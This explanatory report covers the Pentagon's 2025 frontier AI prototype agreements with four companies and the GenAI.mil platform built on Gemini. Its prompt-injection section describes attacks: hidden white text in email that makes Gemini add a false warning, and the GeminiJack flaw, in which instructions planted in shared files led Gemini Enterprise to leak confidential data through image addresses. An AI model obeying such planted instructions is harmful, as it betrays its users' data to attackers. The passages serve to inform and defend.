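# The Pentagon's $200 million frontier AI agreements and the GenAI.mil platform

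## Who awarded the four agreements and what a $200 million ceiling means

In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with four American companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The companies were OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Each agreement allowed up to $200 million of prototype work. Later that year the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its roughly three million military, civilian and contract personnel can use commercial AI models. Since an executive order in September 2025, the department has also called itself the Department of War. Its documents now use both names, and "the Pentagon" refers to the department under either one.

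OpenAI received its award first, on June 16, 2025. Google, Anthropic and xAI received theirs on July 14. GenAI.mil opened on December 9, with Gemini as its first model. Reports from January 2026 about the Pentagon's deals with these companies, or about GenAI.mil, therefore describe arrangements already in place.

The $200 million figure is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon can spend under each agreement. When it signed, the Pentagon legally committed only $1,999,998 to each company, about 1% of the ceiling. Lawyers and budget officials call the committed amount an obligation.

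### The office that made the awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded all four agreements. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered its creation in December 2021. The office's own history, CDAO's *Organization*, traces it to four bodies that were already working together: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's staff, and a data analytics program called Advana. Its charter, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5105.89, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), makes its head the Pentagon's senior official for AI. The duties include writing policy, building shared tools, and developing methods for testing AI systems. The testing duty is relevant to later criticism of the awards.

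The CDAO reported to the deputy secretary when it signed the agreements. On August 14, 2025, a month after the last three awards, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". It quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force lieutenant general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, on the message the force would take from such a move: "This isn't a priority." But six days after the order, a CDAO statement (2025) promised that the change would speed up the use of AI across the department. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new structure let the CDAO "move much more quickly".

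By then the under secretary, Emil Michael, oversaw much of the Pentagon's technology work. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* groups the CDAO with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Defense Innovation Unit and several other organizations under Michael as chief technology officer. The reorganization came too late to shape the four awards, but it matters for what might follow them, because the under secretary for research and engineering is one of the few officials who can approve a large production contract that follows a prototype.

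The CDAO (2025) said when it announced the awards that it had used its "organic acquisition authority". In military usage, "organic" describes something that belongs to a unit itself, so the office could buy on its own account, without going through the contracting staff of the Army or another agency. That power comes from section 808 of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2021, which told the secretary of defense to delegate buying authority to the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Sharothi Pikar, then the CDAO's acquisition chief, covered the later history in a slide briefing for industry. According to that briefing (Pikar and Kehner, *Welcome*), the CDAO inherited the authority from the center through memos of December 2021 and February 2022, and its own procurement office began work on November 30, 2023. That office was about a year and a half old when it made the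 OpenAI award.

As Congress first enacted it, section 808 let the director commit no more than $75 million a year to new contracts and barred new contracts from October 1, 2025, though existing ones could continue. The text is in *Acquisition authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, in AGORA's archive of AI laws. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2024 AI Provisions* reports that a later act raised the limit to $125 million and extended the authority through 2029. A wiki is weaker evidence than the statute, but the choice between the two figures makes little difference. The four ceilings total $800 million, far above either limit, while the four obligations total $8 million, well below both. The awards are therefore consistent with section 808 only if the limit applies to the money committed rather than to the ceilings.

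### What a prototype agreement is

The CDAO became a buyer through Section 808. The form of the four deals comes from a different law, section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets the Pentagon carry out prototype projects through "other transactions". These are binding agreements that are not procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements, hence the name. Congress wanted a way to work with companies that would not accept ordinary defense contracting.

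The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* uses "prototype" broadly, to include a proof of concept, a business process, agile software development, and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A trial of an existing chatbot on a staff officer's paperwork would qualify.

A project qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. The first is that at least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution participates significantly. The second is that every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor, and the third is that sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost. A project that meets none of these can still qualify if a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances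 justify the arrangement.

The award records for all four companies list significant nontraditional participation and report no outside funding, which suggests that the agreements qualified under the first condition. Google counts as nontraditional because the term doesn't depend on size, and the same records class all four recipients as large businesses. Broadly, a contractor is nontraditional if it has gone at least a year without doing Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting standards, the detailed rules on how contractors must track and charge their costs. A very large company can remain nontraditional if it sells to the government mostly at commercial prices. Late in 2025 the Senate tried to add another way to qualify, based on how much research cost a firm could charge to defense contracts. Washington Technology's *Expanded ‘non-traditional’ contractor definition dropped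 from final NDAA* (2025) reported that the final act left out the change.

The agreements mainly free the companies from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook that governs most federal buying. An article in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Issue 249* (2025), a newsletter on defense acquisition, notes that without standard intellectual property clauses, the two sides have to negotiate who owns what and who may use which data. Being able to negotiate these terms is a large part of the attraction for an AI company. The records also show that all four agreements are exempt from cost accounting standards and don't require a subcontracting plan.

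The statute still applies federal procurement ethics law to these agreements and requires officials to use competition "to the maximum extent practicable". It also has two safeguards that depend on dollar amounts, so the difference between an agreement's ceiling and the money obligated has legal consequences.

The expected cost of an agreement determines who must approve it. If the Pentagon expects a prototype project to cost more than $100 million and up to $500 million, including options, the head of the contracting activity must determine in writing that the project qualifies and that this kind of agreement is essential to its success. Until December 2024, a more senior official made that decision. Above $500 million, a senior procurement executive must decide, and the congressional defense committees must receive 30 days' notice. An agreement expected to reach $200 million falls below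 that threshold, so the notice requirement did not apply to these four. It would have applied to a single $800 million agreement. There is no sign that the CDAO chose four agreements to avoid telling Congress, and signing separately is the obvious way to contract with four rival companies.

The other safeguard requires any agreement that provides for payments of more than $5 million to let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, examine the company's records. A $200 million agreement would exceed that threshold but a $1,999,998 agreement would not, so whether the requirement applies depends on how the unpublished text of each agreement provides for payment. The requirement need not cover a company that, in the previous year, signed no other agreement giving the government audit access. The contracting office can also waive it in the public interest if it notifies Congress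 first.

For a company, the most valuable feature of such an agreement is the chance to receive follow-on production work without a new competition. If the Pentagon used competitive procedures to choose the participants and they complete the prototype successfully, it may give them a production contract or another agreement of this kind, even if the original request for proposals never mentioned the possibility. For software, "production" means sustaining the prototype or putting it into wider use. If the follow-on will cost more than $100 million, one of a few designated officials must determine in writing that it is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify the congressional defense committees at the time.

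A company that accepts $2 million for a prototype also gains an advantage in winning a larger contract later, which may be worth more to it than the prototype money. Congress has recently extended this advantage. According to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026), the defense act for fiscal year 2026 allows a production award without further competition after a commercial solutions opening, a flexible type of call for commercial products, provided that the opening was competitive.

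### Four records with nearly the same terms

The Pentagon publishes its larger awards every weekday. OpenAI's appears in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), and the other three appear in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). All four are for building prototypes that apply frontier AI to serious national security problems, both in warfighting and in what the Pentagon calls its "enterprise", meaning its administrative and business side. Nothing in the wording shows that the CDAO wanted different work from Google than from Anthropic.

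A second set of records comes from HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award data. *HQ08832590012* covers OpenAI, *HQ08832590013* covers Google and *HQ08832590014* covers Anthropic. The fourth record, *HQ08832590015*, covers AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. The CDAO's announcement of the same day lists xAI in place of AIQ Phase.

| Company | Agreement number | Recipient on record | Date of notice | Period in award record | Ceiling | Obligated at signing |
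|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | June 16, 2025 | June 16, 2025 to June 15, 2027 (at first, to June 15, 2026) | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Google | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | Google Public Sector LLC | July 14, 2025 | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | Anthropic PBC | July 14, 2025 | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
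| xAI | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | AIQ Phase LLC | July 14, 2025 | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |

Each agreement committed $1,999,998, about 1% of its $200 million ceiling. Together, the four committed $7,999,992 against combined ceilings of $800 million. The Pentagon could spend the remaining $792 million or so but had not committed it. All of the committed money came from the fiscal 2025 budget for research, development, test and evaluation.

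Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted that the combined $800 million was not guaranteed and was small beside the roughly $10 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI alone had reported the month before. At that rate, OpenAI took in the equivalent of the $2 million obligation in under two hours. The money committed on the first day is therefore very unlikely to have been why these companies signed.

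The notices give each agreement "a value of $200,000,000", but the award records list far less. HigherGov's entry for Google lists a potential value of $1,999,998, the same as the amount obligated, and so marks the agreement "100% Funded". The entries for Anthropic and AIQ Phase show the same figures. Both values can be right. The most likely explanation is that the award data count only the work the Pentagon has ordered so far, while the notices give the most it could order. A search of federal procurement data will therefore show four agreements worth $2 million each, although the press reports $200 million each.

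The notices and the records also give different end dates. All four notices list an estimated completion date of July 2026. The records for Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase list July 14, 2027, two years from the start, and already listed that date within weeks of signing. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, also described "two-year contracts" the day after the July awards. Neither the notices nor the records explain the difference, but July 2026 may have been the target for the first funded work and 2027 the end of the whole agreement.

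OpenAI's case is clearer because its record changed. The agreement was first listed as running for one year, to June 15, 2026, close to the date in the notice. By March 31, 2026, when an official last edited the entry, the end date had moved to June 15, 2027, in line with the other three companies, and the potential value had risen from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. The one-dollar increase looks like bookkeeping attached to the extension, though HigherGov gives no reason for it. More importantly, the entry showed no larger increase nine months into an agreement with a $200 million ceiling.

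The same entry now lists the office of the under secretary for research and engineering as the awarding agency, while the other three list the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The difference reflects the CDAO's move in August 2025. All four list the same awarding office, code HQ0883.

The evidence for Google, Anthropic and xAI ends earlier. Their entries were last edited on August 15, 2025, and as of that October showed no money beyond the first obligation and no production contract. They don't cover 2026. That gap matters for Anthropic because Fortune (2026) reported the "apparent cancellation" of the company's Pentagon contracts after a public break in February. Any later changes to the agreements would appear under the same four numbers in the federal procurement data that sites such as HigherGov republish. A production contract would have its own number, and a sizable one would normally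 also appear in the Pentagon's daily notices. A successful prototype could therefore lead to spending that doesn't appear in the original agreement's record.

### How the CDAO chose the four

The records describe the agreements as competed, "full & open", through a "program solicitation", but do not link to one. The field for the number of bidders reads "Not Applicable". The records therefore do not show whether any other companies applied or how the CDAO judged the offers.

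The word "Competed" matters in practice because competition at the prototype stage is one of the two conditions that let the Pentagon skip it at the production stage. A rival AI company contesting a later production award to OpenAI or Google would presumably start by asking what the 2025 competition consisted of.

The official notices call each award a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". Two press accounts described the awards differently. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* said that the four companies would "compete for task orders" under a new contract vehicle. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* called the awards indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, in which the government sets a maximum and then buys by individual order. The notices support neither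 description. The same day's list uses the indefinite-delivery label for other companies, so the Pentagon was plainly distinguishing between the two types of deal. Each company also has a separately numbered agreement, and nothing in the records ties the four into a common vehicle.

The mistake is understandable because indefinite-delivery contracts and prototype agreements can both have a large maximum and a small first commitment, with more money following only if the buyer wants more work. The difference is that the Federal Acquisition Regulation applies to indefinite-delivery contracts but not to prototype agreements.

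### What the companies were to build

The CDAO announced on July 14 that the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agent is an AI system set up to carry out a task of several steps, using tools or files, with limited human direction. In an example from Breaking Defense, a generative model can write a vacation itinerary and suggest hotels, while an agent can also book the rooms with your credit card. The outlet added that the military had already tried agents on staff work that once needed a person, and that the military severely restricted but did not ban projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorization.

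The "mission areas" were loosely defined. Doug Matty, then head of the CDAO, spoke of "Joint mission essential tasks" in warfighting as well as intelligence, business and enterprise information systems, which together cover almost everything the Pentagon does. Such vagueness is normal at the start of a prototype agreement, because part of the work is finding out what the technology is good for. But it also makes later judgments of whether a prototype has succeeded hard for outsiders, and success is the other condition for a production award without competition.

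The same announcement distinguished these awards from everyday access to AI. The CDAO said it was "also" providing generative models for general use. Staff at the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the secretary's office could use them through an Army service that runs on Ask Sage's software. Others would find models embedded in existing data systems such as Advana and the Maven Smart System. The announcement also mentioned a partnership with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. That agency, not the CDAO, later negotiated Google's price of 47 cents per agency for Gemini.

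In July 2025, the Pentagon had prototype agreements for AI agents and a separate effort to give ordinary staff access to chatbots. GenAI.mil's purpose places it in the second effort. A company's $200 million agreement does not by itself show that the agreement paid for the company's model on the website.

The Pentagon limits what information people may put into any model through its security grades for cloud services, called Impact Levels. Level 5 allows controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but still needs protection, such as many personnel files and technical drawings. Level 6 allows secret information. An Army order for Google's cloud services, in HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-W519TC25FA214*, covers Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, with "Secret" beside the last. According to CDAO's history, GenAI.mil operates at Level 5. Users can therefore paste in an internal supply report, but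 not a secret intelligence report.

The levels rate the security of the cloud hosting a model. They do not measure the quality of the model's answers or whether it behaves predictably under attack, which outside experts pressed the Pentagon about in August 2025.

### The dispute over testing

DefenseScoop, a news site that covers military technology, asked the CDAO what it had done to check the four companies' models before making the awards. A defense official replied by email that the Pentagon would "assess both the opportunities and risks" of the models as part of the prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". When asked to clarify, the official declined.

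Shanahan, the former head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center who later objected to the CDAO's move, told DefenseScoop that the office had missed an easy chance to say it was working with each company to understand how the company tests its models, including by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Shanahan did not object to experiments and advised, "Play around with it," but said that officers who want to use a model for intelligence analysis or operational plans need grounds for confidence in it, which must come from both the companies' own results and the government's own tests.

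For that reason Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. A government that has the weights can examine and run the model on its own terms instead of relying on the company for much of what it knows, as it must when it has access only to a service. Anthropic answered, "we do not share our model weights". The company also pointed to an international certification for AI management and to public rankings of its models' resistance to manipulation, but gave no details of any testing with the Pentagon. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond.

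Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, went further and argued that the Pentagon had clearly not assessed the models properly. Khlaaf said that proper evaluation takes much longer than these awards seemed to allow, and that the Pentagon had recently cut its operational testing office by half. The models' published results also suggested to Khlaaf that they would not meet the usual standards for critical military systems. Grok had just praised Adolf Hitler in public after xAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions, which in Khlaaf's view showed how easily a company, or an adversary, could push a model toward a particular view.

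Khlaaf inferred most of this from the pace of the awards and the tone of an announcement, and had no inside knowledge of what the CDAO had tested. The Pentagon can also fairly answer, as its official partly did, that a prototype project is how a buyer finds out whether something works, so demanding full testing before it begins means asking for the results in advance. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts may not need such checks, but thought that these did because the CDAO had itself tied them to "critical national security challenges".

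Khlaaf's better argument is that an experiment can do harm before anyone relies on its results. If the Pentagon trains a commercial model further on sensitive military data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers. Someone may also have planted a hidden behavior in the model through the web pages the company trained it on. And errors in routine administrative work can add up and affect important decisions. How serious these risks were in this case depends on what data the CDAO let the companies' models access, which the official's reply did not address.

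DefenseScoop also asked whether the CDAO had made any awards under the four deals. The official declined to answer directly, although the Pentagon's public daily notices had already listed the first $1,999,998 for each company.

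## Google's agreement and the launch of Gemini on GenAI.mil

The CDAO described all four agreements in nearly the same words, but Google was more specific about its own. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), published on the day of the award, listed what the Pentagon "may deploy". The list included Tensor Processing Units, the chips Google designs to train and run AI models, and Agentspace, software for searching an organization's files and building agents. It also included the use of all Google's data centers in the contiguous United States, which Jim Kelly, the Google vice president responsible for federal customers, called unique among the Pentagon's cloud suppliers.

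In a paragraph about Google's record, Kelly also mentioned air-gapped cloud systems, which run with no connection to the internet, as products the Pentagon had already approved for secret and top-secret data. Kelly did not say that the new agreement would pay for any of them. The phrase "may deploy" did not commit anyone to anything. The Pentagon had obligated just under $2 million, which would buy little dedicated AI hardware.

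Five months later, GenAI.mil opened with Gemini for Government, Google's package of Gemini models, search and agent tools for US agencies. Of the items on Kelly's list, Agentspace most clearly reached the site, apparently under a new name. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists Gemini Enterprise as a core component, and the technical name for that product's administrator role still contains the word "agentspace". The service also uses Google's data centers, since it runs in the company's commercial cloud. Users can't program Google's chips, though the chips may well process their prompts. Google's launch announcement does not describe an air-gapped system.

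Neither the Pentagon nor Google mentioned the July agreement when they announced the website's launch, though this overlap makes it easy to treat the website as a product of that agreement. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* called the website "the fruition of a $200 million contract".

### The launch on December 9, 2025

The CDAO's announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), credited the site to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in Emil Michael's research and engineering office. Google Cloud (2025) said the CDAO had selected Gemini. The accounts are compatible because the CDAO had been part of Michael's office since August.

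Many employees learned of the site from a pop-up on their work computers. Some took the message for a cybersecurity test, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), an article from the Pentagon's own news service. Posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then confirmed the tool was real. "I expect every member of the department to log in, learn it," Hegseth wrote, and told staff to work it into their daily routines immediately.

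To log in, a person needed both a common access card (the standard Pentagon identity card) and a connection to the Pentagon's unclassified network.

The announcements were less clear about what people could do that they couldn't before. Several parts of the military already had their own chatbots. Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025) reports that the Pentagon did not immediately respond to a question about new capabilities, and that a Google representative replied with a link to the Pentagon's press release.

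### Why Gemini came first

Google said it was selected because it already had Level 5 authorization, its tools suited everyday office work, and its commercial cloud could serve a very large number of users. Google had an interest in presenting its selection favorably, and the Pentagon published no comparison of Gemini with the other companies' models.

The authorization is the most convincing of the three reasons, because later events fit it. The Pentagon clearly intended to offer other models, since a menu on the site at launch listed Grok, ChatGPT and Claude as coming soon, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025). But ChatGPT did not arrive until August 31, 2026, "after months of security testing", as *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported. Grok joined the same day. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*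 (Vincent, 2026) noted that both had by then cleared Level 5. Claude never arrived, for reasons related to the terms of use rather than security testing.

The design of Google's government cloud may also have helped. Some suppliers keep government customers in physically separate data centers, while Google uses its ordinary commercial data centers and separates the government's data with software controls. Karen Dahut, the chief executive of Google Public Sector, said in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) that this lets Google get its commercial software accredited faster than its competitors can. She also made the untested sales claim that no other cloud provider could have launched at that scale.

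### Three kinds of use

Michael said on launch day that GenAI.mil would serve "three primary use cases", which DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) listed as organizational, intelligence and warfighting activities. GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale* reported his examples of each. Organizational use meant making the Pentagon run more efficiently as a large employer. For intelligence, Michael wanted AI to go through satellite data that analysts never have time to examine. His warfighting examples were logistics planning and modeling, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out GenAI platform to all personnel, using Google’s Gemini* also mentioned combat simulations.

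At launch, the service mainly suited organizational work. Google described it as a tool for "unclassified work" such as bringing in new staff and speeding up contracts, and GenAI.mil did not reach the classified networks where much intelligence and operational planning takes place. Michael said classified versions would follow. The three uses therefore describe the Pentagon's general plan for its AI tools better than they describe the website in December 2025.

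Office work and military operations can be hard to separate. Google's examples of administrative tasks included summarizing policy handbooks and creating "detailed risk assessments for operational planning". A unit can write such an assessment without using classified information, but a mistake in it could still get someone hurt.

### From login to answer

Suppose a supply officer needs to know how to store a new shipment of lithium batteries. The officer inserts an access card, opens GenAI.mil in a browser and chooses Gemini. A green banner at the top of the page reminds users what information they may and may not enter.

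The officer then types a question, called a prompt, and attaches the base's storage manual. In *A first look at GenAI.mil*, Rugge and Schaeffer tested the early version and found that it could analyze PDF documents, spreadsheets and images, and turn a PDF into a PowerPoint presentation. But it did not keep files from one query to the next, so users had to upload the same documents each time.

The next step is retrieval, because a long manual may contain hundreds of pages, most of them irrelevant to batteries. In a typical system, software divides the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds their text to the prompt. The model receives the officer's question with, say, the five most relevant paragraphs of the manual. Engineers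 call this technique retrieval-augmented generation.

Gemini for Government can also retrieve passages from the web, which the CDAO described as grounding "against Google Search". This probably overstates how much of the web the service covers. Google sells one version of web grounding that uses the full Google Search index and another, described in Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise*, that uses a smaller index selected for healthcare, finance and government customers. Google refreshes fast-changing pages in the smaller index every six hours and the whole of that index every 24 hours.

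Google's guidance for government customers lists the smaller index as an authorized feature and explains how to turn off the full search. The guidance covers Level 4 and FedRAMP High, a civilian security standard, but not GenAI.mil's Level 5 setup, so it doesn't show which version the Pentagon uses. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the site seemed to draw on stored copies of web pages, which sounds more like the smaller index than a live search.

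The smaller index comes with stricter data protection, since Google does not log what customers send to it. But Google Cloud's *Configure grounding for Gemini Cloud Assist*, a guide to another Google product, acknowledges that the smaller index "might lead to lower quality responses" than full Google Search.

Finally, the model writes an answer using the question, the passages from the manual and anything retrieved from the web. The site reportedly places citation markers beside material from the web so the officer can check its source. It also displays a reminder to double-check everything.

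### Does grounding make the answers reliable?

In its launch announcement, the CDAO said that web grounding served "to ensure outputs are reliable and dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The claim that grounding reduces this risk is well founded, but some risk remains, so grounding can't ensure that outputs are reliable.

A language model writes by predicting likely next words from patterns in its training text. It has no separate store of facts. If the supply officer asks for the maximum storage temperature and the model never learned the figure, it can produce a plausible wrong number about as easily as the right one. Retrieval helps because it puts the relevant paragraph into the prompt, and copying a number is much easier than recalling it.

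But retrieval may return last year's manual or a rule for civilian warehouses, and the paragraph it finds may itself be wrong. Even with the right paragraph, the model can leave out an exception or combine figures from two rules. If none of the passages contains the answer, the model may guess from its training. A citation shows where a passage came from, but the officer still has to open the source to check whether it supports what the model wrote.

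The defense official who spoke to DefenseScoop thought web grounding made matters worse. The Pentagon's earlier tools mostly drew on documents users had chosen. On GenAI.mil, web content was on by default, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Users could switch it off, but someone new to AI would not know the setting existed or why it mattered.

The official's phrase "in any context" is too broad. For a question about a recent change in airline baggage rules, a current web page is a better source than a model's memory, which also comes largely from web text and carries no citations. The official's point about default settings was stronger. An officer who asks about battery storage may not notice that the answer mixes the base's manual with a manufacturer's website, and for military work the manual is the authority. Giving the model the right documents and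 turning off web access would be safer for that task.

People need training to make such choices. The CDAO promised free training, and Lopez gave the address of an online course the day after launch. Eight days later, the official told DefenseScoop that there had been "no training whatsoever" on the tool. Either the course did not cover these settings or people had not heard about it. By March 2026, Google was running regular training sessions and office hours with the CDAO.

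DefenseScoop sent detailed questions to Michael's office, which did not answer them before publication. Google replied that the site uses retrieval across several kinds of media and linked to a document on how it selects its web index, but did not answer the specific questions. Neither launch announcement gave an error rate for Gemini on military documents, so the announcements do not show that it is as "reliable" as the Pentagon hoped.

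### What happens to the Pentagon's data

Google promised never to use the Pentagon's data on the platform to train its "public models". This addresses the fear that a passage from an internal memo might turn up in an answer to a member of the public. The word "public" leaves open whether Google could train other models on the data. Google's standard cloud terms are broader. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the company won't train or fine-tune any AI model on a customer's data without permission.

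A promise not to train on data doesn't prevent a company from keeping it. Under the same standard terms, Google may log prompts to detect abuse, and a customer that wants nothing kept has to take specific steps. The Pentagon may have negotiated stricter terms, but neither announcement mentioned how long the system keeps prompts or who can read them. Service members asked DefenseScoop these questions in the first week.

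The site's Level 5 grade rules out secret information. DefenseScoop's sources said the Pentagon had also prohibited users from uploading personal data, even though a Level 5 system can hold many kinds of sensitive personnel records.

Because Google separates government data with software, much depends on how each agency configures that software. Google tells Level 4 customers to create their project inside a restricted folder and keep it in US data centers. Some features in the package aren't authorized at that level, and administrators have to turn them off manually. Others can't be turned off, so Google advises agencies to train their staff not to use them. The Pentagon's engineers may have had more help with GenAI.mil, but under Google's guidance the authorization covers only certain features and settings, and users may see others on the screen that it doesn't cover.

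### Prompt injection

Level 5 certification covers the cloud rather than the model, so it offers less protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive the user's question, the retrieved passages and any hidden instructions as one stream of text, and they have no completely reliable way to tell which parts they should follow.

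IT Brew (2025) described a demonstration of an attack on Gemini's email summaries. A researcher hid a command in an email by setting the text in white, at zero size, on a white background, so the recipient saw an ordinary message. When the recipient clicked the button to summarize it, Gemini read the hidden command and added a false warning to the summary.

A more serious case involved Gemini Enterprise, the product at the core of Gemini for Government. In June 2025 researchers at the security company Noma found a flaw they named GeminiJack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, an attacker could plant instructions in an ordinary shared document, calendar entry or email. When an employee ran a routine search, the system retrieved the planted item along with genuine ones, and the model followed its instructions. These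 could make the model gather confidential material and put it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then sent the material to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything.

Noma reported the flaw to Google the day it found it, and according to SC Media the two had resolved it by November 2025. Google has not disclosed the technical details of the fix. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents, and its entry on the flaw, *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), is dated December 9, the day GenAI.mil opened. Google had already patched the flaw by then, and none of these reports describes an attack on the Pentagon's site.

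GenAI.mil also offered fewer routes for an attack like GeminiJack, which depended on the model's access to an employee's email, calendar and shared documents. In the spring of 2026, GenAI.mil still could not reach users' email or SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. Users complained about this, but it blocked the easiest way to get a planted document into someone's search. The remaining routes were files that users uploaded themselves, such as a supplier's brochure, and pages in the web index. The risk will grow if the Pentagon connects the site to its email, as many users would like.

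At the launch, TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* relayed a warning from the news site Cybernews that prompt injection could give Russia, China, North Korea or Iran another way to steal data. It also quoted Joshua Copeland, a cybersecurity expert at Tulane University, who described a different danger, that any compromised workstation or access card account "now comes with a powerful AI console". A spy who has taken over someone's account can ask the model to summarize whatever that person can see, without having to hide instructions in a document.

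The CDAO did not mention prompt injection in its launch announcement. It said that the site's certification made the tools "secure for operational use", which doesn't address the problem. Google has answered only in general terms. Ross Richendrfer, a company spokesperson, told IT Brew in July 2025 that defending against these attacks was a "continued priority" and that Google trained its models against them through red-teaming. In a post on its security methods, Google described several layers of defense, including reminders placed around the text a model reads to carry out the user's task and ignore hostile instructions. These reminders make attacks harder, but they are text in the prompt, as the hostile instructions are.

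Google also sells a filter, Model Armor, that screens prompts and answers for attacks of this kind. Google's July 2026 guidance lists Model Armor as authorized under the civilian standard, but an outside assessor was apparently still reviewing it for Level 4. The guidance also includes instructions for Pentagon customers on turning it off. An agency that followed the compliance rules strictly could therefore lack one of Google's main defenses against prompt injection. Whether GenAI.mil has the filter is not public.

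Prompt injection is a problem beyond Google and the Pentagon. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reported that the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, considers it a persistent concern for state governments too.

### Agent Designer

On March 10, 2026, Google added Agent Designer, a tool that lets GenAI.mil users build their own agents by describing what they want in ordinary language. Kelly (2026) suggested in *Gemini for Government* using it for repetitive administrative tasks, such as drafting award submissions or breaking a large project into a checklist with deadlines. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggested uses closer to military work, such as writing after-action reports, which record what went well and badly in an operation or exercise, and memos based on images containing controlled unclassified information.

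One of Kelly's examples was the read-ahead, a short paper that a senior officer reads before a meeting. A staff officer who writes one every week could build an agent to draft it. They would open Agent Designer and write instructions such as "Using the papers I attach, write one page covering the background, the decision needed and each office's position. List any figures that disagree." They would then upload the unit's template and two or three good past read-aheads as reference documents, and test the agent on last week's papers to find its mistakes. Each week after that, they would attach the new papers, check the draft against them and send it on.

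*Improved but incomplete*, a DefenseScoop review by Silas Schaeffer, one of the two early testers, described an agent that Schaeffer had built to write a brief on personnel recovery news every morning. The agent could write the brief on schedule but couldn't email it to anyone, even Schaeffer, so someone would have to send it by hand. Agents could use only public sources and uploaded files. To share an agent, its maker had to add colleagues individually, and they then had to know where to find it in the menus.

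For these reasons Schaeffer thought that Agent Designer was largely a way to customize a chatbot, which fairly describes most of what it did that spring. For most office tasks, an agent that can't open a shared folder or send a message needs a person to give it the files and send out the results. Even so, Agent Designer is the closest thing on GenAI.mil to the "agentic AI workflows" that the four agreements were meant to produce.

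The Pentagon also supplied ready-made agents. Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents* reported that there were eight at the start, for jobs such as summarizing meeting notes, building budgets and checking a proposed action against the national defense strategy. The last job takes more judgment than the other two, because such strategies are broad enough to support many different proposals.

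Michael told Bloomberg Government (*Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026) that the agents would start on unclassified networks "because that's where most of the users are". Talks about classified networks were already under way and later led to a separate contract. According to Nextgov, the agents on GenAI.mil were authorized to work at Level 5. In July 2026, however, Google's general guidance still listed Agent Designer as awaiting approval even at Level 4. The Pentagon probably approved the feature for its own site separately from Google's standard package.

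### Later models and tools

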